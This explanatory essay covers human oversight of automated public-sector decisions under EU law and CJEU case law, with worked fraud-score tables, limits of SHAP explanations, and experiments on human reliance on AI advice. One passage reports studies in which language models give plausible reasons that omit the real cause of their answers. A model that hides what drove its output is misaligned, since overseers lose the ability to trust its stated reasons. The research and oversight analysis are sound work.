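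The closest case to the welfare office comes from Austria, where the public employment service developed a model to estimate jobseekers' chances on the labour market. A lower court had accepted that counsellors, who could depart from the estimate, took the final decision. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and asked how far the estimate in fact determined counsellors' decisions. So a public body cannot escape Article 22 GDPR just by giving its staff the formal right to disagree.

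### Passenger data: checking matches that are mostly wrong

Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading.

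An officer has to review every match individually before the unit may pass it on. In 2018 and 2019, these reviews showed that the software was wrong about at least five of every six people it identified. The Court concluded that the suitability of the whole system essentially depends on the human check working properly.

It was unusually specific about what that requires. Member states must give the officers clear rules and objective criteria for their review, and the unit must document the review. An officer may forward a match only if something in it supports a reasonable suspicion and there is no reason to believe that the automated processing leads to discriminatory results. If the officer's result differs from the software's, the police must give preference to the officer's. The unit also needs enough staff and resources.

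All of this requires officers to know what counts as reasonable suspicion and to recognise discrimination, but not to program. To recognise discrimination, they need figures on many cases, as the welfare office's case handlers do.

The judgment is also the CJEU's clearest statement on machine learning. Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, the Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. A fraud score whose weights stay fixed after training would not fit that description, but the Court's broader concern about opacity can apply to it just as much. Because AI is opaque, the Court reasoned, it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Individual review could then become pointless, and the people affected might lose their right to an effective remedy, especially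 if they want to show that the result was discriminatory.

Still, the judges were interpreting a directive on mass surveillance of air passengers and did not ban opaque models in benefits offices. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) read this ruling and SCHUFA as linking meaningful human intervention to fairness. The passenger-data ruling supports that reading better because it makes human review a condition for using the results, while SCHUFA treats human intervention as only one safeguard among several.

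### Would a formula or source code be enough?

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her not creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court found that the agency owed her a better explanation, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that decision thought the agency had already told her enough.

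A second court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

The CJEU instead held that people affected by an automated decision have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. By the same reasoning, a printout of the source code would not either. The agency cannot excuse itself by saying its method is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

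An explanation of this kind for a housing-benefit claimant might read: "You moved three times in two years. With one move, your score would have been 61 instead of 83, and we would not have stopped your payments." To write this, an official doesn't need to be able to read code, but must know which data the model used and be able to get a result for the changed data, perhaps from a colleague or a tool. The official must also make sure that the explanation describes the score the office really used, which Dun & Bradstreet failed to do.

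Code and formulas can still matter to a court. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the claimant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. In the passenger-data case, it had already required that judges reviewing a decision be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. A judge may therefore need an expert's help to review a decision, even if a clear two-sentence explanation is enough for the claimant.

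### Article 86: an explanation even if a human decided

The right that CK relied on is tied to automated decisions under Article 22. If the welfare office proves that its handler really decided, the claimant can therefore lose the GDPR's right to an explanation of the score, even if the score influenced the handler.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills much of this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes based on a high-risk system's output, even if the system only assists a human. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the main grounds for it. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, consider this right more useful than the GDPR's for people in court proceedings, because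 judges mostly use AI for support. They also note that legislators added the right late and that the Act contains hardly any other procedural rights.

The article does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish general explanations, such as how a system works and how well it performed in tests, from specific explanations of how it arrived at a particular output. A claimant who wants to contest a score of 83 needs the specific kind. Metikoš and van Domselaar also warn that an explanation can sound plausible without reflecting what the model really did.

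A Bulgarian court has already asked the CJEU about Article 86. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the article covered the company's automatic calculation of fees. The court asked whether consumers have a right to know which elements and parameters produced their invoices, according to the official notice, EUR-Lex's *Yettel Bulgaria* (2025). The case is a poor test of Article 86 because phone billing is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III.

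A question in another case, C-245/25, is more relevant to overseers. As listed by EU Law Radar, the question is whether an expert satisfies the right to an explanation by verifying the AI's result using professional skill and experience. The wording of Article 86 suggests not. The expert's check may make the result more reliable, but the person affected still would not know what part the system played.

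### Can an official rely on an output they cannot explain?

General administrative law also requires public authorities to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use AI. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes this duty on the EU's own institutions, and national laws impose it on national authorities. In Germany, for example, a written administrative decision must normally state the main facts and legal grounds that led the authority to take it. For courts, the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights includes a right to a reasoned judgment. Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law applying this right to judges' use of AI.

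One can argue from this duty that an official who cannot explain an output may not lawfully rely on it. If the office stops someone's housing benefit because "the risk analysis indicated irregularities", the claimant doesn't know what to rebut and a judge cannot review the reasoning. The CJEU's concern about matches that nobody can understand supports this argument.

The usual reply is that the decision can rest on independent reasons. Suppose the score only prompts the handler to look more closely, and the handler then finds payslips for a job that the claimant never declared. The decision cites the payslips, and the claimant can dispute them without knowing anything about the model. The score then works much like an anonymous tip. In the passenger-data ruling, the court accepted this structure, since a match can go further only if the officer's review finds grounds for suspicion.

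The reply is convincing only if the reasons are independent of the score. A handler who decides because of the score and then looks for reasons to write down has not stated the grounds that led to the decision. It would help to ask whether the handler would have decided the same way without the score, but people are not very good at judging this about themselves.

The argument is also too demanding of the individual official. The duty to explain falls on the authority, so an official may get the explanation from a colleague or the provider. But if nobody at the authority can obtain one, the score should carry no weight in the decision.

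The choice of whom to investigate is the hardest to support with independent reasons. The payslips may justify stopping the benefit, but the office found them only because the model picked out this claimant, and the model may pick out single parents twice as often as others. Article 22 covers that choice only if it affects the claimant seriously enough. A letter asking for two documents probably does not, but a rent payment frozen for three months almost certainly does.

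## Can someone who does not program check a machine-learning model?

"Checking" a machine-learning model can mean four different activities, and only one of them normally requires code. This matters because many welfare offices employ nobody who can program, yet someone there has to find out, for example, whether a model picks out single parents too often. Case handlers can't tell from their daily work, because they see one file at a time and the answer depends on thousands.

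### Four kinds of checking

To check the input facts, a handler compares the data the model received with the claimant's real circumstances. If, for example, the model counted three changes of address because the municipality renumbered the street twice, the handler can find this out with a phone call, provided the screen lists the data behind the score. Handlers can learn to recognise unsuitable input data without knowing statistics. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a catalogue of compliance questions for AI in hiring, includes one on whether overseers have had guidance on this.

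To judge one output, the handler must decide whether the score makes sense for this person, given everything the handler knows, including facts the model never received. This takes knowledge of benefit law, some experience of how people live, and time. The handler also needs one statistic, how often high scores turn out to be wrong.

Measuring the error pattern means counting, over many cases, how often the model is wrong and for whom. The office needs the logged scores, the results of its investigations and a way to tell which group each claimant belongs to. Article 13, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs. The calculation only requires division, so the office can do it in a spreadsheet.

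Inspecting a model's internals means reading its source code, training data and learned weights. This requires programming, a good deal of statistics and access that providers tend to refuse. A specialist might discover, for example, that the developers trained the model on a column that investigators fill in only after they suspect fraud. The model would then do very well in tests and much worse on new claims.

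| Kind of check | Access needed | Statistics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input facts | The claimant's file and the data the model used | None | None |
| One output | The file, the score and the claimant's own account | How often high scores are wrong | None |
| Error pattern | Logs, investigation results, group membership | Percentages; a sense of what could be chance | None to read the results; a spreadsheet or a little code to produce them |
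| Internals | Code, weights, training data | Advanced | Yes |

### A table shows what no single file can

Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud model on 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 commit fraud. The model flags 800 of those 1,000. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claimants, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. About 14 per cent of the 5,750 flagged claimants have therefore committed fraud.

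The model in the municipal office described earlier had the same detection and false-positive rates, but about one in four of its flags was right, because fraud was twice as common there. An agency therefore can't rely on the share of correct flags that a provider measured in another city.

Now suppose 20 per cent of the claimants belong to a group B. They commit fraud as often as everyone else, and the model detects their fraud equally well. But it wrongly flags 12 per cent of the honest claimants in group B and only 3.25 per cent of the other honest claimants.

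| | Group B | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Honest | 19,800 | 79,200 | 99,000 |
| Honest but flagged | 2,376 | 2,574 | 4,950 |
| False-positive rate | 12% | 3.25% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 20% | 14% |

Group B makes up a fifth of the claimants and receives 2,376 of the 4,950 false flags, or 48 per cent.

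A handler cannot see this in any single file. A handler who opens the file of an honest claimant from group B sees a high score, looks into it and clears the person, as with any other false flag. Even if every handler did this perfectly, 2,376 honest people from group B would still have been investigated.

Seeing many files can make a handler's judgement worse. Of 40 flagged files, about 18 will come from group B. A handler who knows that the group makes up a fifth of all claimants may conclude that its members cheat more than others, even though they cheat at the same rate. Someone who tracked the results for months might notice that flags on group B are rarely confirmed, but would then already be measuring the error pattern.

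A reader can interpret the table without code by dividing 2,376 by 19,800 and 2,574 by 79,200. The first result is almost four times the second. The reader does have to choose the row carefully, because the model detects 80 per cent of fraud in both groups and a comparison of detection rates alone would show no difference. Overall accuracy is even less useful. The model classifies 94.85 per cent of claimants correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would reach 99 per cent.

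### Where the figures come from

Real agencies don't know how many fraudsters they miss. In this example, 200 fraudsters are among the 94,250 claimants the model did not flag, and a random check of 1,000 of those files would find about two. These missed cases hardly affect the false-positive rate. If the agency wrongly counts the 40 undetected fraudsters in group B as honest, it gets a rate of 11.98 per cent instead of 12.

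A harder problem is that "honest" in practice means that investigators found nothing. If they search more thoroughly in group B, or treat an ambiguous form there as fraud, the records will show some false flags as correct. Only rechecking a sample of closed cases would reveal this, and experienced case handlers are better placed to do that than programmers.

Small samples can also mislead. With 50 honest claimants from each group, the expected number of false flags is six in group B and one or two in the other group, and that gap could be due to chance. With 400 from each, the expected numbers are 48 and 13, which chance can hardly explain. Somebody at the agency has to know this, but it is introductory statistics and has little to do with programming.

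If group B is an ethnic minority, the agency may have no record of who belongs to it. Article 4a permits the agency to use data on ethnicity to look for bias, but only under conditions such as strict access controls and a written record of why other data would not do. So the table may take months of legal preparation, even if it is easy to read.

### How SHAP divides up a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the most common methods behind explanation panels like the one described earlier. SHAP is a feature-attribution method, meaning it gives each input, or "feature", a share of the result. It starts from the average score of all claimants and adds this claimant's data one input at a time, measuring how far the score moves with each. Because the size of each step depends on the order of the inputs, SHAP averages over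 all possible orders.

In an invented example, a model has only two inputs: whether the claimant has just started a new job and whether a second adult lives at the address. The average score is 20, and a claimant to whom both apply scores 80. If SHAP gives the model only this claimant's new job and fills in the address data from other claimants, the score averages 40. If it gives the model only the second adult and fills in the job data the same way, the score averages 30.

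| Order | New job adds | Second adult adds |
|---|---|---|
| New job first | 20 | 40 |
| Second adult first | 50 | 10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 35 | 25 |

The panel would show +35 for the new job and +25 for the second adult, and 20 + 35 + 25 gives 80. A handler can see that both inputs raised the score above the average. If the second adult moved out last year, the handler also knows which error to correct first. The panel therefore helps the handler check the input facts.

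The handler would be wrong to conclude that the score would have been 45 without the new job. When other claimants' job data are substituted, the score averages 30, because the model reacts mainly to the combination. The two numbers on the panel are correct, but the panel doesn't show the effect of the combination.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar medical example. A doctor uses a model to predict heart disease, and the SHAP value for a 43-year-old patient's age is −0.22. The doctor may naturally infer that patients of about the same age have similar values. If a chart of many patients' SHAP values rises with age, the doctor may also infer that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that risk generally rises with age. All these inferences can be false. In one of the paper's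 charts, the SHAP values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls, because a change in age also changes how other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, affect the prediction.

Mathematical results support this. SHAP is "complete", meaning that its values add up to the difference between this score and the average, and "linear", meaning roughly that it treats each input separately when the model does. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for moderately complex models, such as ordinary neural networks, using a method with these two properties to predict how the model reacts to a changed input is in general no better than guessing. An input with a SHAP value of zero may still affect the score. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that for some models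 the calculation ranks provably irrelevant inputs above relevant ones.

These are worst cases, and the proofs do not rule out that explanations work for simple models. If a model just adds up points for each input, as an old-fashioned scorecard does, SHAP values mean what a layperson would expect. An agency that wants its handlers to use explanations therefore has a good reason to ask for such a model, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

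For complex models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary. A handler can do this without writing code if the provider builds a form for it. The changed file has to describe a person who could exist, because a score for, say, a 19-year-old with a retirement pension is meaningless.

Such tests have limits too. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old loan applicant who learns that she would have been approved with an account balance of $14,000 instead of $4,000. She saves for two years and applies again, but by then the model may refuse her because she is 34. They propose that the provider supply a card with each explanation, stating how far it holds, for example only while the applicant opens no checking account. For SHAP, the card would include a range showing how much the prediction could actually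 change. If the range is wide, the user knows not to rely on the chart. The provider, which has the model, would then have to work out these limits, rather than a handler who has never heard of SHAP.

Handlers may not read the details. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a focus study, experts described SHAP plots as "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought the explanations might mislead. In a study of industrial control systems, *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), practitioners skipped the breakdown and went straight to the recommendation, so the developers removed the raw values. That is sensible for someone adjusting a machine, but in a benefits office it would leave the handler with only the recommendation, which the explanation was supposed to help them question. Whether explanations help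 people catch errors has to be tested in experiments.

### Why a neat explanation can miss an unusual case

Suppose a foster carer takes in four children in one year, one after another. The model records four changes of household and returns a score of 88, and the panel attributes most of the score to "household changes". This may describe the model accurately, but the panel does not show that the training data contained only two foster families, or that the model has no input for fostering. An attribution method can only distribute the score among the inputs the model has, so the panel cannot show that the changes came from fostering, which is the fact that matters here.

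In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, observes that explanation tools typically clarify routine decisions. They may not expose a model's limits in outlying cases, where human oversight is needed most, and a coherent explanation can even create false confidence. The EDPS would prefer welfare systems that detect cases they are not equipped to handle, such as those in which income records contradict the declared income, and pass them to a person.

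That helps with contradictions that the developers foresaw. The foster carer's file contains no contradiction, so the software would probably not refer it to a handler. A handler who knows what a foster placement looks like will recognise it in seconds, with or without the panel.

### Proxies and drift

The model in the example does not need an input that records who belongs to group B. Other inputs can act as proxy variables, meaning that they correlate with a characteristic the model never received. Postcode can be a proxy for ethnic origin, and part-time work for being a mother. Deleting the sensitive column therefore does not ensure that the model treats groups equally. A provider can truthfully say that "the model does not use ethnicity" even if the model has a 12 per cent false-positive rate for one minority.

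The table shows such a disparity whatever the proxy is, because it only counts results. Finding the proxy is harder. One can change the postcode in a few hundred files and rerun them, but the scores may barely change if surnames, bank details and type of employment carry much the same information. A specialist might then have to retrain the model without several inputs at once. Local knowledge can shorten the search. A data scientist would see only a date in "wages paid on the 21st", but a handler may know that the only employer in town that pays on that day is a cleaning company with a mostly migrant workforce.

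Drift is a change in the world or the data after the developers have finalised the model. Suppose a recession puts many people on short hours, and their incomes begin to fluctuate in ways that used to indicate fraud. If the false-positive rate in the example rises from 5 to 7 per cent, the model flags 6,930 honest claimants instead of 4,950. Total flags rise from 5,750 to 7,730, and the share that are correct falls from about 14 to 10 per cent.

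A team leader with a monthly chart would see the number of flags rise within weeks, and would see the share of correct flags fall later, once investigators had closed the cases. But some systems always flag a fixed number of cases, such as the 5,750 with the highest scores. The number of flags then stays the same however badly the model drifts, and the team leader can detect the drift only from the results of investigations.

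Neither chart requires code, but finding out why the model drifted and repairing it usually does. The instructions for use must at least state the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, including software updates, so a layperson can ask when the provider last tested the model on recent claims.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give reasons in plain sentences, but those reasons need not describe what led to the output. Suppose an agency uses one to assess applications for hardship payments, and the output reads: "Refusal recommended. The applicant has sufficient savings." A handler can understand that without knowing about SHAP. But the model generates the reason in the same way as any other text, and the applicant's savings may not be what led to the recommendation.

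Researchers have shown this by introducing a known influence on a model's answer and checking whether its explanation mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which they arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. The early models GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong. They gave detailed reasoning for the wrong answer and never mentioned the position.

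Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and the cause of an answer may appear only in that reasoning. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three such models mentioned a planted hint in 93 to 98 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 0 to about 5 per cent of their final answers. An official who sees only the answer would miss the hint almost every time. Access to the reasoning text would help in these cases, but the text is not always reliable. A survey of the research, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), covers "silent" corrections, where the written steps contain a mistake but the final answer is right, so the steps cannot be how the model reached it.

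*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cites evidence of the same problem in leading models when no hints are planted, as one would expect in an official's work. For example, a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give a plausible argument each time.

A handler can test a stated reason without programming. In the hardship case, the handler would set the savings to zero, leave the rest of the file unchanged and run it several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. If the recommendation is still refusal, the savings were not decisive, even if they were the stated reason. If it changes, the savings mattered, but the applicant's name or clumsy spelling may have mattered too, and each needs its own test.

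### Is oversight of real-time systems impossible?

So far the agency has had time to count and rerun files, but a camera system that identifies people as they walk through a station leaves much less time. Tica and Santuber (2025) argue in *Computing Human Overs[a]ight* that real-time computer vision makes the oversight required by Article 14 "useless".

Tica and Santuber argue that the overseer of a vision system sees something different from what the system processes. The system turns each image into a grid of numbers and calculates patterns and probabilities from it, while the overseer's screen shows a version re-rendered for human eyes. Events for which the developers trained no category may never trigger an alarm. The overseer sits in a control room and can watch and report a malfunction, but has little power over what happens on the street. They conclude that the role is mainly symbolic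 and exists so that a human being can be held legally responsible. They contrast it with the operations room of Cybersyn, a Chilean government project of the early 1970s, where people debated the incoming economic data and could act on it.

Speed strengthens the case. A station with 200 cameras, each recording 25 images a second, produces 5,000 images a second, and no team could look at them all, let alone check the model's calculations. The same problem arises with AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of such systems, finds Article 14 naive in assuming that overseers can follow their behaviour in real time.

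Tica and Santuber write as critics of law and media and offer no experiment or engineering proof. In their later paper *From Computer Vision to the Vision of Law*, about an art installation based on the same research, they call the interaction mechanisms in Article 14 vague and underdeveloped. This criticism is milder and easier to defend than a claim of impossibility.

The best reply is that Article 14 does not require what they show to be impossible. Overseers must be able to understand a system's "relevant capacities and limitations", but they need not follow its calculations. A doctor who knows how often a blood test gives a false positive and which medicines distort it can use the test responsibly without being able to build the analyser. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defends a similar standard, on which overseers need enough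 knowledge to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it, but may be ignorant of much else. Sterz and colleagues also hold that overseers need real power to intervene, so they would agree with Tica and Santuber that someone who can only watch is not an effective overseer.

On this view, someone who does not program can check some of the camera system's results. When the system reports a match, two officers can finish the two-person check described earlier in a minute, before anyone stops the passenger, without knowing anything about the numbers inside the model. However, they cannot use this check to find a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise.

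An older argument about operators in industrial plants and cockpits, from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), causes difficulties for both sides. If designers can fully specify a decision, Bainbridge argued, a computer will make it faster than a person, considering more factors and using more exact criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, because if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that same judgement should decide which results to accept.

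Her argument supports Tica and Santuber's point that nobody can verify a live vision system image by image, even with training. But it does not fully support their word "useless", because Bainbridge also discussed what can help, including automatic alarms and displays of target values. She added that if a person must follow the details, the computer has to make decisions using methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. At a station, that could mean holding back each match until two people have confirmed it, and at a benefits agency it could mean using the scorecard. Whether to accept the loss of efficiency is a policy question.

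The reply on behalf of Article 14 is also open to objection. Knowing a system's capacities and limits is meta-level knowledge, and it doesn't tell a handler what to do in a particular case. Suppose a claimant seems honest to the handler, but the model gives a score of 90. If the model finds fraud that handlers overlook, the handler's impression is weak evidence against the score. The handler in the example is in a better position, because 86 per cent of flags are wrong and an investigation can establish who was right. If the agency bought the model only because it is cheaper than people, Bainbridge's premise that the machine is better fails, and a handler with enough time can check it. But the checking uses up some of the time the agency hoped to save. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance got worse with computer support, because operators still made the decisions themselves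 and had to check the computer as well.

Her objection mostly does not apply to the table, because the table compares flags with what investigators later found, so nobody has to outperform the model or retrace its steps. A monthly count also falls within the period of use that Article 14 covers. But it comes too late for the person the police stopped this morning, and it works only where someone eventually learns whether the model was right. If a model predicts that a visa applicant will overstay and the consulate refuses the visa, nobody will ever learn whether the prediction was right. The reply relies on knowledge of a system's limits, which may not exist for such systems unless the authority sometimes admits people despite a high score and records what happens.

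### Would programming skill be enough?

*Regulating AI Agents* summarises the deployer's duty as appointing people with the necessary "technical knowledge". The wording of Article 26 does not explicitly require such knowledge, but a programmer might still seem the safer overseer.

A programmer who opened the fraud model's source code would mostly find instructions for reading data and adjusting weights, and no line reading "flag group B more often". The disparity arises from the training data and is spread across many weights, none of which means much alone. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP because even experts struggle to interpret complex models. More specialised tools do not always help. *Would this change your answer?* tested interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity, on a small language model and found no improvement from them. So the programmer, too, would have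 to count the errors to learn that the false-positive rates are 12 and 3.25 per cent.

A programmer without knowledge of benefits may also count the wrong thing, treat a lawful foster placement as an anomaly, or accept "investigator found fraud" as the truth. Programming skill adds the ability to find causes. Someone must be able to discover that a software update swapped two columns, that the provider tested the model on its own training data, or that the explanation panel describes last year's version. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of developers who monitor technical functions while experts in the field evaluate the outputs. This division of labour suits these facts better than one overseer with every skill.

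### What AI assistants change

Until recently, an office without a programmer had to wait for someone to produce the table. Now a team leader can describe it to an AI assistant and get the code or the finished result within minutes. There are also dedicated tools, such as the web application presented in *FairAgent* (2025). Users upload a dataset, accept or change the suggested fairness measures and let the software search for bias.

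Someone who does not program still has to know what to ask for. In preliminary experiments, *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) tested two AI agents that build machine-learning models on their own, with seven runs for each of four instructions. When told only to be fair with regard to skin tone, one agent, AIDE, wrote programs that calculated no fairness measure. When the instruction named a measure, three of AIDE's seven programs monitored that measure correctly and tried to improve it. With detailed instructions on methods, all seven included fairness checks and corrections, but the resulting models were no fairer.

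Building a fair model is harder than counting an existing model's errors, and newer assistants may do both better. But the request "check whether this model is fair" is ambiguous even for a better programmer, human or artificial. In the fraud example, an assistant could reasonably compare detection rates, find that they are 80 per cent in both groups, and report that the model is fair. If a team leader instead asked, "Of the honest claimants in each group, what share did the model flag?", the answer would be 12 per cent in one group and 3.25 per cent in the other.

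Non-programmers can also check much of an assistant's work. The flags in the table must add up to the 5,750 in the agency's own records, and they will not if the assistant dropped every claimant with a missing postcode without reporting it. The assistant should also be able to state which number it divided by which, and a colleague can recalculate one cell by hand from a few dozen files.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than writing code. Article 4a forbids the agency to let other parties access sensitive data used to look for bias, so pasting a list of claimants and their ethnic origin into an outside company's chatbot would very probably break the law. The agency could run an AI assistant on its own servers, or it could describe the data's columns to an outside assistant, have it write the code, and run that code internally. With the second option, nobody at the agency has to write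 code, but the agency still needs someone who can run it safely and notice if it fails.

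## How well do people catch AI errors in experiments?

A case handler can have good figures on a system's errors, enough time and full authority to override a score, and still follow a bad one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested how 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy responded to such advice. The researchers ran it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

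### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The professionals chose between applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and had decided in a game how much of an investment's return to pay back to the lender. The researchers used these results and the applicants' personal data to build two types of machine-learning model that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not receive either input.

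Each professional picked one applicant from each of twelve pairs and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 saw advice from a fair model and 477 saw advice from a generic one. The screen showed a grade for every characteristic, so participants could see that being a woman lowered an applicant's grade. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, adds that the researchers explicitly told the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

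The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

The generic model still changed who succeeded. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, but with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality.

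Frequent overrides do not prove that oversight works, because a model's advice can lead to discrimination even when people often reject it. Suppose 1,000 pairs of candidates each contain a man and an equally good woman, and the model always prefers the man. If the professionals pick the man 55 per cent of the time, they override the model 450 times, but 550 men and 450 women still get the job.

The researchers also asked the professionals beforehand which applicants they preferred. These preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no model. So the advice added its own bias without replacing theirs. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences.

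Much less evidence supports the finding on loyalty to employers, which comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers. They saw it as their role to represent their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their past decisions had turned out well.

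Participants who noticed the generic hiring model's discrimination had a financial reason to tolerate it, because in the researchers' own tests that model predicted performance correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the fair model. The study is therefore good evidence on whether people resist unfair advice when it pays to follow it, and weaker evidence on whether they can spot a wrong prediction. A handler in a welfare office may face a similar incentive if the office has a savings target and the handler sees meeting it as part of the job.

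### Following the machine, or following one's own beliefs

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tried to separate automation bias from selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs, such as a stereotype. Participants in the Netherlands assessed school teachers and received a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

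In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the human expert, so there was no evidence that people defer to machines in particular. The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

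The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suspect the scandal had made officials more alert. This is plausible, but they had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal. Overall, the experiments support selective adherence better than automation bias, though the evidence for it does not come from the civil servants.

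In these experiments, "no automation bias" means only that participants trusted the algorithm no more than a human expert. They may have trusted both too much, and a claimant can still lose money when a handler accepts a wrong score, even if the handler would have trusted a colleague's mistake just as much.

Police studies suggest a similar pattern. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Selten and colleagues in which police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. In the paper's own experiment, 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience decided where to send a patrol. In each of eight rounds, they read investigation notes, picked a location, saw the AI's choice, then made a final decision.

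The AI was right in four of the eight rounds, and the notes pointed to the right place in five. The officers averaged about four correct decisions and the lay people about three, so both groups would have done better by following only the notes. Half the officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning first and looked at the AI's suggestion afterwards. Twelve officers are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers had to decide which locations counted as correct, since nobody can know where a patrol would have prevented a crime.

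Selective adherence can protect people when an official with good judgement rejects bad advice, but it does harm when a prejudiced official rejects good advice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also agreed with the generic model more often when its advice matched their preferences. But those preferences affected their decisions just as much without any AI, so the pattern could arise simply because the advice and the preferences each favoured the same choice.

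If handlers in a welfare office close flagged files mostly for claimants similar to themselves, investigations can be unfair even when the score is fair. A team leader who counts flags by group should therefore also count overrides by group.

### More right answers can hide missed errors

People can make better decisions with AI on average and still miss most of its mistakes. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions on the rules for food stamps, a US benefit that helps poor households buy food. These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide on applications. Thirty-one answered alone, and the other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 per cent.

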